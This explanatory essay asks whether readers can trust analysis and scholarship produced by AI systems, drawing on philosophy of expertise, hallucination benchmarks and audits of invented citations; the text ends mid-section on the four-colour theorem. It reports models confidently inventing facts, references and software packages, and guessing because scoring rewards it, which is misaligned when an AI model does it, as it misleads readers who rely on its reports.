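# Can AI produce trustworthy intellectual work? What makes analysis, scholarship and advice worth trusting

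## What intellectual work is for, and how readers judge what they cannot check

Intellectual work is anything offered as information or reasoning, such as a proof, a scientific paper, a legal analysis, a review or a piece of advice. People depend on a great deal of it but can check very little, because they lack the time, data or training. They look instead for other signs that the work deserves belief, such as who wrote it, what other specialists think of it and whether the author stood to gain. People developed these signs to judge work by human authors. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write proofs, papers and advice too, and it is an open question how well readers can use the same signs to decide whether to trust that work.

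Suppose a town councillor must vote on Thursday on whether to close an old road bridge. She has two engineering reports, each with forty pages of clear prose, measurements, calculations and references. One engineer concludes that the bridge can carry lorries for another twenty years, and the other that the council should close it before winter. They cannot both be right, but she has no training in engineering and no money for a third survey.

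### Reliance, trust and testimony

If she votes with one of the engineers, she relies on him. Reliance means acting as if a source will perform as expected. People rely on objects too, as when a parent reads a thermometer to decide whether to call a doctor. Trust involves something more, which the moral philosopher Annette Baier identified in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) as counting on the other person's good will. Someone who merely relies on a person may be counting on habit, fear or greed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. Reliance can also outlive trust. In another of Baier's examples, shoppers may go on buying food after a poisoning scare because they count on the security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

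The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry recounts two objections to defining trust as reliance on good will. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good nature without trusting the victim. Some philosophers replace good will with a moral commitment or an obligation. Most of these views fit a broader definition of trust as reliance that also counts on the source's honesty, care or commitment, so that failure can be a betrayal. The councillor trusts the engineer if she counts on him to have inspected the piers and told her what he found. He has betrayed her if he made up the figures at home, whereas a strain gauge with a hidden fault has only failed. Skipping the last pier because he was cold would be a milder case, somewhere in between. Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let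 down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore the second possibility.

Trust is a reader's attitude toward a source, and a source is trustworthy if it deserves that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A careful, honest engineer is trustworthy even if nobody hires them, and a charming fraud may have plenty of clients. Readers need less trust when they can check more of the work themselves. If the councillor could repeat every measurement herself, she would not need to trust either man.

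What the engineers offer her is testimony, which means telling someone that something is so, with the speaker answerable for its truth. A witness who tells the court that the car was red gives testimony, and so does an engineer who signs a page stating that the north pier is sound. Testimony can take the form of speech, text or something else, as the Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* chapter notes. A thermometer that shows 39 degrees may be just as informative, but nobody has told anyone anything. (Some philosophers argue that only a speaker who can answer for a claim can testify, which would put AI output on the thermometer's side of the line.)

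### Why experts depend on other experts

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that experts are in much the same position as laypeople, so the engineers, like the councillor, believe things they have not checked. He considered a case in which person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig held that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, though they are unusual because they are not evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when one more person finds out that oncologists have studied it. And a chain of people who defer to one another must end with somebody who holds the evidence, or the chain supports nothing. Some philosophers would call B's reasons evidence anyway, but Hardwig replied that most of his argument needs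 only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

Epistemic dependence is having to believe something on the strength of other people's reasons because one cannot assess the evidence oneself. It comes in degrees. A person may not have done the research, may lack the talent ever to do it or the training to tell good research from bad, or may not even understand what the expert's evidence is. Hardwig thought deferring is rational in all these cases, because otherwise the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which seems absurd. He called the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic, and expected anyone who followed it on every subject to end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

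Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him how the team had worked. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 in which the short-lived particles they were looking for had appeared. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig left his readers to choose between two accounts of who knows the result. Either a person can know something vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding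 it, or the team knows it and no single member does.

Scholars routinely depend on others in this way too. Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and looks suspicious, and most footnotes that cite other work are appeals to authority.

Hardwig allowed a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert on one important ground, that she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument themselves. But he had little to offer someone with two experts who disagree. Unless she can rank them, he said, she should suspend belief or, if she must decide, do so on some "admittedly nonrational basis".

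### What a novice can find out about rival experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought that a novice can often judge which expert to trust. She usually lacks the experts' own reasons, he agreed, but she may have other reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than another's. He listed five places to look for them: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

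The councillor already has the arguments, but many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the specialism and she cannot tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She can still see whether each engineer responds to the other's points. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more, even though she cannot judge the answers. She has to use this sign carefully, because quick and smooth replies can come from practice at debating or a lawyer's coaching as well as from mastery of the subject. A convincing manner is the weakest evidence where people pay well for it.

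She might instead ask how many other engineers agree with each side. Goldman's warning here concerns a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. The reason is a matter of probability, and some invented figures bring it out. Suppose that engineer X judges a bridge unsafe in 80% of the cases where it is unsafe, and in 20% of the cases where it is sound. His verdict is then four times as likely if the bridge really is unsafe, and a reader who began at even odds should move to 80%. Now a colleague, Y, agrees with him. If H is the claim that the bridge is unsafe, and P(a | b) is the probability of a given b, the two verdicts together have the strength

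[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The first bracket is 4. If Y copies X every time, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, and the reader stays at 80%. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the second bracket is still 1. If Y ran his own equally accurate survey, the second bracket is 4, the product is 16, and the reader should move to about 94%. So the reader needs to know whether Y would have caught a mistake by X. Y could have caught one by using separate data or by closely checking X's reasoning for faults X had missed.

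The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic does hold for a follower who agrees as readily with errors as with truths. It is less clear how many real followers are like that, since people may use some judgment in choosing whom to follow. Either way, a headcount alone is poor evidence, and Goldman thought that a small group of reliable and independent experts could outweigh a larger one.

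Degrees, licences and ratings also summarise the opinions of other experts. An examining board certifies candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the board regards as fundamental. Certification is useful to a novice if the board knows its subject, but misleading if the whole field is weak. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrable skill. American courts have faced the same difficulty. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended a combination of four criteria, but two of these, general acceptance and peer review, still rely on the opinions of other experts.

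Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover than competence. The councillor may learn that one of the engineers works for a firm that builds replacement bridges. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that any particular study was wrong, but a reader would be careless to ignore it. Sincere people can be biased too. Bias is hardest to see when a whole discipline shares it, for instance because everyone in the field gains from overselling its results to funders. Asking more experts from the same field does not help then.

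Goldman thought that track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argued that a novice can use them, even though she is no better at judging an expert's past answers than the present ones, because she can sometimes check a statement later that she could not check when it was made. Almost nobody in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such things right in advance must have some knowledge or method that others lack, particularly when there are too many possible answers for guessing to work. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether it runs after the engineer has left. Once a novice has verified a few experts, she also has some reason to trust the people they have trained or recommend.

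But the reader often cannot get the record. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. In other cases the outcome comes too late or not at all. If the council closes the bridge, nobody will find out whether it would have stood.

Hardwig had earlier raised a more general worry. A patient might catch an obvious quack by asking questions, but to confirm a suspicion about a doctor she would generally have to know what doctors know. Deciding which credentials are relevant, or whether a reply met the objection, also takes some expertise. Track records suffer least from this problem, because people can interpret a visible outcome without an expert. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

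### Where the text comes from when the author is an AI system

The AI systems that write reports are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The system picks a piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. To train the network, developers run it on enormous quantities of text, measure how far its predictions are from what came next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They do this with a method called backpropagation, whose history Hila (2024) recounts in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that this stage leaves a vast amount of information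 about the world in the weights, which questions can draw out. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people, from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from another model that marks answers against a rubric. Present systems can also issue a search query or run a calculation, and the surrounding software adds the result to the text that the model continues from. They can also write out long runs of intermediate reasoning before answering, which takes more computing and has brought large improvements. An agent is a system that carries out many such steps with little human input, such as searching, reading, calculating and then drafting a report.

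If one of the councillor's two reports came from a system like this, it would read like testimony. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) note in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that people may treat fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it does not reflect accuracy. They also distinguish a reader who accepts a correct answer after examining the evidence from one who accepts it because the presentation encouraged deference. Only the first reader has good grounds for believing the answer.

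Each of the five kinds of evidence then raises a question. Does a well-argued report show knowledge if the system writes equally well about everything? If three other LLMs agree, did they reach their answer independently, or were they all trained on much the same text? If the model has passed an engineering examination, does the pass mean what it means for a graduate, whose examiners could assume a good deal of ordinary human competence? Whose interests might have shaped the answer: those of the company that trained the model, the business that offers it to the public, or the users, whose approval the training may have rewarded? Does a track record come from this version of the model, with these tools, on questions like this one? Marchal and colleagues also point out that AI agents may get information from other AI agents, so a reader would want to know where Hardwig's chain ends and whether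 anyone there has looked at the bridge.

### Four goods that a work can supply

Whether the councillor can trust a report is a separate question from whether the report is valuable. An entirely trustworthy report may be worth very little if the council demolished the bridge it describes last year. Intellectual work can provide at least four goods: a true result, understanding, a credited place in a shared record, and the growth of the person who did the work. A good paper or thesis often provides them together, so they are easy to treat as one thing, but each can occur without the others.

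People can get a true result without understanding it. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and believes it, without knowing what a quark is or what makes a particle fundamental. His belief is true and he could pass it on, but he could not explain it or use it to work anything else out. Hila similarly distinguishes reliably correct results from comprehension. For some purposes, people only want the result. The councillor needs to know whether the bridge will hold, and she doesn't have to understand metal fatigue for that.

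Intellectual work can also give readers understanding without any new result. Suppose a teacher hands out an unsigned page that explains why there are infinitely many prime numbers. The students already knew this fact from their textbook, but after reading the page they see why it is true, and some of them can adapt the idea to another problem. The page earns nobody credit for a discovery, since the result is more than two thousand years old, and the teacher, who has explained it every year for a decade, learns nothing from writing it out again.

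The 99-author paper shows how credit can outlast the usefulness of a result. Bugg thought the team's measurement was good, but he expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years and the paper to be of no general interest within five. Physicists would then take their figures from somewhere else. The paper would still record who had made the measurement, when and by what method, and later researchers who built on it would still need to cite it.

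People can grow by doing intellectual work even when the result is poor. A student in a first laboratory course measures the acceleration due to gravity and is off by 10 percent. Physicists have known the value for centuries, and only the marker will read the report, but the student has learned how to handle the apparatus and look for the source of an error. If he had copied the correct value from a friend, his report would have been more accurate, but he would not have learned what the experiment was meant to teach.

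## Reliability: how often the source is right, and in which cases

The councillor needs a true result, so it matters to her how often a source like this one is right. Reliability is the share of a source's claims in a stated class of cases that are true. People tend to quote a single percentage without naming the class, which can mislead badly.

Suppose an AI system answers 98% of common questions correctly but only 70% of rare ones, and 95% of the questions people ask it are common. Overall it is right

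(0.95 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.70) = 0.966

or 96.6% of the time. Someone with a rare question who goes by that figure will expect about one wrong answer in 29, but the real rate is three in ten. Rare questions are a twentieth of the total and produce 44% of the errors. The overall figure also depends on the mix. If people consult the system only when they are stuck, so that half of their questions are rare, the same system is right 84% of the time.

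Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and a source may do better in some than in others. The councillor's question is about engineering, about bridges, and about riveted iron bridges over tidal rivers. The last class is closest to her case, but it may contain no past answers to count. She may also not know which features of her case matter. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal without seeing it. An image classifier estimates how likely the animal is to be a dog rather than a wolf. The classifier has a high success rate, but it relies on snow to identify wolves, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Its success rate holds only for pictures composed in the same way, and the person deciding doesn't know this.

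### How errors accumulate

If a report makes 50 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 90% chance that every claim is true, each would have to be 99.8% reliable.

Real claims are seldom independent. If all 50 claims in a report rest on one measurement, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that the whole report is true could stay close to 98%. How much a single error matters depends on the work. A survey of other people's research can still be useful with one false sentence in 50, but each step in a load calculation uses the one before, so one wrong figure may make the answer wrong.

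### What recent tests have measured

Researchers call a statement a hallucination when a model has made it up or its sources do not support it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics to 36 models, without letting them search. They kept only questions that were hard for leading models, and told each model to answer only if it was confident. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, tied for the most correct answers, with 39%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it got 81% wrong and gave only a partly right answer, or none, to the rest.

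That 81% leaves out GPT-5's correct answers, so it isn't the share of all its answers that were false. The table gives the figures a reader would want to know, calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
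| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's published hallucination rate was only 26%, but its definite answers were about as likely to be true as GPT-5's. Haiku avoided errors mostly by leaving questions unanswered, which is useful if the reader can look elsewhere but does not make the remaining answers more reliable. The best model also varied by subject, with models from three different companies leading across the six broad fields.

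Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, came closer to the way people use these systems. They prepared 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, and had another model play the user and ask follow-up questions. They told the models being tested to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge split the answers into single claims, fetched the cited works and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration.

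Many of the remaining errors had a real source attached. In one example, a model cited the right paper for a set of test questions but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper existed would have missed this error. The judge also makes mistakes. When two postgraduate students annotated more than 120 claims by hand, the judge agreed with their verdicts on content 87.9% of the time. The 30% is therefore an estimate, and it applies to deliberately obscure material. On SimpleQA, an older set of short questions with settled answers, GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%, which is close to the practical maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably faulty.

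A developer could quote the 95% and a critic the 30%, since both figures describe leading systems with web search. We can also divide the cases by language. *HalluScore* (2026) reports factual hallucination rates on Arabic questions that tend to provoke false answers: 25.15% for GPT-5, 33.01% for Claude Opus, and more than 80% for some other models.

Models have been slow to improve at recommending packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers install by name. They sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested nearly 40,000 outputs from each of five models. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best rate in an earlier study of 2024 models was 3.59%. Two of the five were small, cheap versions, so the result may understate what the largest models can do. Developers have released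 stronger models since these tests. The exact rates will soon be out of date, but the wide differences between kinds of question are a reason to distrust any single figure for a new model too.

### Why training can reward guessing

How developers score their models may be part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Jackson and colleagues, argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Even a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns an average of a quarter of a point. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) looked at four benchmarks that have dominated public rankings of models and found that none gives credit for declining.

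A ranking changes models only through developers, when they train on the same questions or on similar ones with the same scoring, or choose between versions by their scores. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Song and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and the chance of being right is p, guessing gains p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). Jackson and colleagues set k at 1, so a model gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Setting k at 3 would raise the threshold to 75%. A model that declined every question would score zero under their rule, and only three of the 36 models scored higher.

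Declining well requires some calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. If 200 answers are each given with 90% confidence, about 180 should be true. Good calibration would help the person with the rare question, whose answer would be marked 70%. But a calibration score can hide the same problem as a reliability score. If the imaginary system marked every answer "96.6% sure", its confidence would exactly match its success rate over the whole mix of questions, but the label would be useless for telling a common question from a rare one.

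### Counting invented references

Researchers can count invented references on a scale that would be impossible for most kinds of error, because they only need to check whether each cited paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that invented references are usually correctly formatted and relevant to the sentence they are cited for. Such a reference might, for example, put a real author's name on a plausible title that nobody published.

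The widely reported count of 100 invented citations at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, comes from GPTZero, an AI-detection company with a commercial interest in the problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and that its staff confirmed invented citations in 53 of them, about 1%. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these 53 papers.

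Academic researchers have found higher rates elsewhere. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Their software extracted about 740,000 references, searched databases for matching titles, and flagged 2,950 papers for a manual check. Only a tenth of the flagged papers cited something that did not exist, so simple title matching can raise many false alarms. Confirmed cases rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and reached 3.7% of papers at EMNLP 2025. These are minimum counts, because the software concentrated on references that mentioned the ACL conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

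The following year, the programme chairs of ACL found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted for the 2026 conference. They rejected all of these papers, though a later decision sent them through the normal resubmission process. The numbers in computing education are smaller but have also risen. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

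The broadest estimate of invented references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, cleaned up the entries they couldn't find, and searched for those again in Google Scholar. Some real references can't be found because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the failures above the rate from before LLMs were widely used. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a biology preprint server), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). If the trend continued to December, these four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

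An audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* (2026) found far fewer invented references, 4,046 in PubMed Central papers over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for that collection in August 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two, and much of the gap probably comes from the methods. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as invented only if the number led to a different work and nobody could find the title. Many invented references may have no number. The statistical estimate can include those, but it cannot show that any particular reference is invented, and it would also count references whose titles became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but the increase is much harder to doubt, because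 the *Lancet* audit also found a rise, from one affected paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Neither audit proves that an LLM invented a given reference. Fraudulent paper mills could have produced some of the invented references, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. However, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording suggests heavy LLM use.

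These counts reflect the combined work of model, author and reviewer. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 collected by Zhao and colleagues, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references in models' raw output were invented. The published rates are far lower, partly because authors remove some errors and partly because people still find most references without asking a model. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that later checks left 85.3% of the invented references in the published versions.

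Software can help check references, but it isn't always reliable either. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Faulty references were unusually common in this sample. If RefChecker flagged sound references at the same rate in a list of 1,000 with ten faulty ones, it would produce about 500 false alarms.

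### Pritchard's argument that reliability is not enough

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) rejects an assumption behind the discussion so far, that a high enough success rate would make AI trustworthy. He accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that it is still not safe, in a sense unrelated to AI safety. A belief is safe in this sense if, formed in the same way in similar circumstances, it would not easily have been false.

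1. Trusting a source means relying on it, and relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome one is counting on could not easily fail to happen.
2. The outcome one wants from a source of information is the truth, so a trustworthy source could not easily be wrong.
3. Knowledge requires safety too. A person who knows something could not easily have been wrong, given how she came to believe it.
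4. Generative AI could easily be wrong, even though it is usually right.
5. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and a person who believes something only because an AI system produced it does not know it.

Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails at every jump. He considers it reliable but not safe, and thinks nobody should trust it. In his lottery example about knowledge, someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper. He adds that most people would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket because of the odds alone.

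The case against generative AI rests on its hallucinations. Pritchard thinks a hallucinating model is neither trying to get the answer right, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to get it wrong, as a liar is. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. He points out that a model usually withdraws a false claim as soon as the user objects, which would be odd behaviour in a deceiver. Image-recognition systems can also describe one picture correctly and fail on another that people can't tell apart from it. He concludes that accuracy is only a default for these systems, and that they can easily depart from it in surprising ways.

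The parachute example doesn't show that people care about safety apart from probability, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of death is a terrible risk whether or not the parachute has a design flaw. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve so that failure could not easily happen. But if two independent parachutes each open 99% of the time, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps, which is reason enough to carry the second. And if a fragile parachute failed once in a billion jumps and a sturdy one once in a thousand, it would be strange to choose the sturdy one. The lottery example better supports the claim about knowledge. Someone could accept that claim and still hold that the councillor, who has to vote on Thursday, may act on a very probable answer without knowing that it is true.

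Safety also matters to the reader because a good record can depend on easy conditions. A car that barely starts each morning may have a perfect record because the winter has been mild, and that record is a poor guide to whether it will start in the first hard frost. Similarly, an AI system that scores well on familiar questions may fail on slightly different ones, so a reader has good reason to ask how it would do on those. In this sense, safety is close to reliability across nearby cases, including some that nobody has tried yet.

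### What has to be safe

Pritchard's claim that generative AI could easily be wrong is about the technology as a whole, but safety is a property of a particular belief and the way someone formed it. If a student asks a current model for the capital of France, it is hard to see how the answer could easily have been false. A defender of AI could say the same of a great many answers. Pritchard could reply that the student's method is to believe whatever the model tells her, and that this method will soon give her a false belief about something else. Who is right depends on how broadly the method should be described, which the definition of safety does not specify. A reader who can tell easy questions from hard ones, and believes only the answers to easy ones, has a safer method than one who cannot, even if both use the same model.

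*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Rewording a question can therefore expose some unreliable answers, since an answer that changes with the wording is unsafe to rely on. An answer that stays the same through 20 rewordings has passed a useful test, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Adding web search changes the method, and it halved the error rate on the *HalluHard* questions. A system that finds the right page and reports it accurately is more like the newspaper reader than the person reflecting on the odds. But a 30% error rate is still far too high for the answers to count as safe, and a real citation can make a claim seem credible even when the source does not support it. The case for calling answers safe is much stronger for short questions about well-documented facts, though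 a 95% success rate would not by itself meet Pritchard's standard.

Users can also check the output, and Pritchard agrees that someone who watches for hallucinations and finds independent support can gain knowledge with the help of AI. His conclusion is only about people who take the output on trust, so it is narrower than his title suggests. It still applies to many people, since authors who had looked up every reference would hardly have published so many citations to works that don't exist.

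Newer systems weaken the argument from indifference but don't refute it. The picture study that Pritchard cites dates from 2019, long before the systems he is discussing. If scoring rules encourage guessing, different rules might discourage it, and models differ widely in how often they decline to answer in the *AA-Omniscience* results. Guessing therefore looks more like something developers can change than a fixed feature of generative AI. Pritchard himself says that developers could in principle solve the problem. On hard questions, though, the measured error rates still support his claim that these systems could easily be wrong.

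### Believing the output of a process nobody can follow

A different objection is that nobody can see how an LLM reaches its answer. Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits mean she could never know them all. LLMs are opaque in at least the first sense, even to their developers. An engineer can read any of the model's billions of weights, but usually cannot use them to explain why it gave a particular figure for the load on the north pier.

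Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process, one they cannot follow, if they have independent grounds for thinking it reliable. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, builds on Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They list four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

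In a weather simulation, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its forecasts with the weather. No set of equations defines a correct answer about an old bridge, so an LLM can hardly be verified in this sense. It can be validated, though, and the tests of factual error do this. They give fairly strong grounds for believing a model with search on simple, well-documented questions, but grounds for doubt on obscure legal or medical ones.

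Robustness analysis tests whether a result holds when the assumptions or inputs change. Anyone can test an LLM this way by rewording a question or asking it again, but few readers of a finished report will know whether its author did.

An LLM's track record is harder to use because developers replace models often, and a new version may do better on some kinds of question and worse on others. Companies also control access to most leading models, so outsiders may not be able to repeat an old test on the same model. An old record is still informative where error rates have barely changed between generations, as with invented software packages.

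Of the reasons to trust simulations, their builders' expertise applies least well to LLMs. Climate modellers usually understand the climate and can recognise a suspicious result. But an LLM's developers may know nothing about bridges, and the engineers who could judge its report on one had no part in building the LLM.

So computational reliabilism can justify belief in an LLM's output on questions similar to those people have tested it on, but much less on other questions. The defence is incomplete because testers can examine only the kinds of cases they think of. In Babushkina's example, inspecting the classifier would reveal that it relies on snow. Testing it on photographs of wolves on grass would also have revealed this, but someone would first have had to suspect that the background mattered.

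## Checking the work itself: what a verified proof establishes

A reader who checks the work itself does not need to know its source's track record. Suppose a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those two numbers takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them in a minute. If the product is 8,051, the claim is true, whether the stranger is a mathematician, a liar or a machine that guesses.

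Verification means checking the work itself instead of trusting its source. If readers could verify everything an AI system produced, they would not need to know whether it hallucinates, how it reached its answer or whose interests shaped it. This holds when the check is complete, as it is for the multiplication. But most checks miss some errors, and readers still depend on the source for whatever a check cannot catch.

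### How much a passed check is worth

Let p be the share of a source's works that are wrong before anyone checks them, and d the share of those wrong works that a check catches. If the check never rejects a correct work, the chance that a work which passed is still wrong is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If a source gets a fifth of its reports wrong, 200 of every 1,000 are bad. A check that catches 90% of the bad reports stops 180 and lets 20 through with the 800 good ones, so 20 in 820, or 2.4%, of the reports that pass are wrong. If the check catches only half of the bad reports, 100 get through and the figure is 11%.

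The source's own error rate still matters after the check. If a source is wrong 2% of the time, about 1% of its reports that pass the weaker check are wrong, compared with 2.4% for the first source after the stronger check. A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Another 90% check would cut the 2.4% to about 0.25% if it worked independently of the first, but would leave it at 2.4% if it missed the same 20 reports. That is a real risk when one language model checks another that had similar training.

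False alarms also do some harm. If 200 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a check catches 90% of those but also rejects half of the good ones, roughly as the RefChecker software did with sound references, then 420 reports pass. Of these, 20 are wrong, or 4.8%.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

Someone deciding whether to use an AI system also has to count the hours. Let w be the time she would need to do the job herself, g the time it takes to get a draft from the system, and v the time it takes to check the draft. If the draft fails the check, she does the job herself after all. Using the system then saves time, on average, if

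g + v + pdw < w

Suppose the job would take her ten hours, asking for the draft takes half an hour and checking it takes three. With p at 0.2 and d at 0.9, she rejects 18% of drafts and does those jobs herself, so she spends an average of 0.5 + 3 + 1.8, or 5.3 hours. Asking for a draft saves her time on average as long as checking takes less than 7.7 hours.

This leaves out the errors that go undetected. If she makes a serious mistake in 1% of the jobs she does herself, using the AI leaves one in about 2.2% of jobs, including her own mistakes on the drafts she redoes. She saves 4.7 hours per job, but the risk of a serious mistake rises by 1.2 percentage points. That is worthwhile if a missed mistake takes less than about 400 hours to fix, but not if it could cause a bridge to collapse.

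Spot checks take less work than checking everything, but they catch less, and they are better at exposing a careless report than at finding a single error in a careful one. If ten of a report's 50 references are bad, a reader who looks up ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad one. If only one is bad, the chance of finding it is 20%.

AI has the clearest advantage where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of 8,051 or a timetable without clashes. The councillor with the two engineering reports cannot easily check them, because a full check would require surveying the bridge.

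### The four-colour theorem and proofs nobody can read through

Mathematical work should be the easiest kind to verify, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A competent reader can check it without a laboratory or outside data. But a proof can be too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about what to do in that case.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. They argued that if any such map needed five colours, the smallest one would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in that smallest map.

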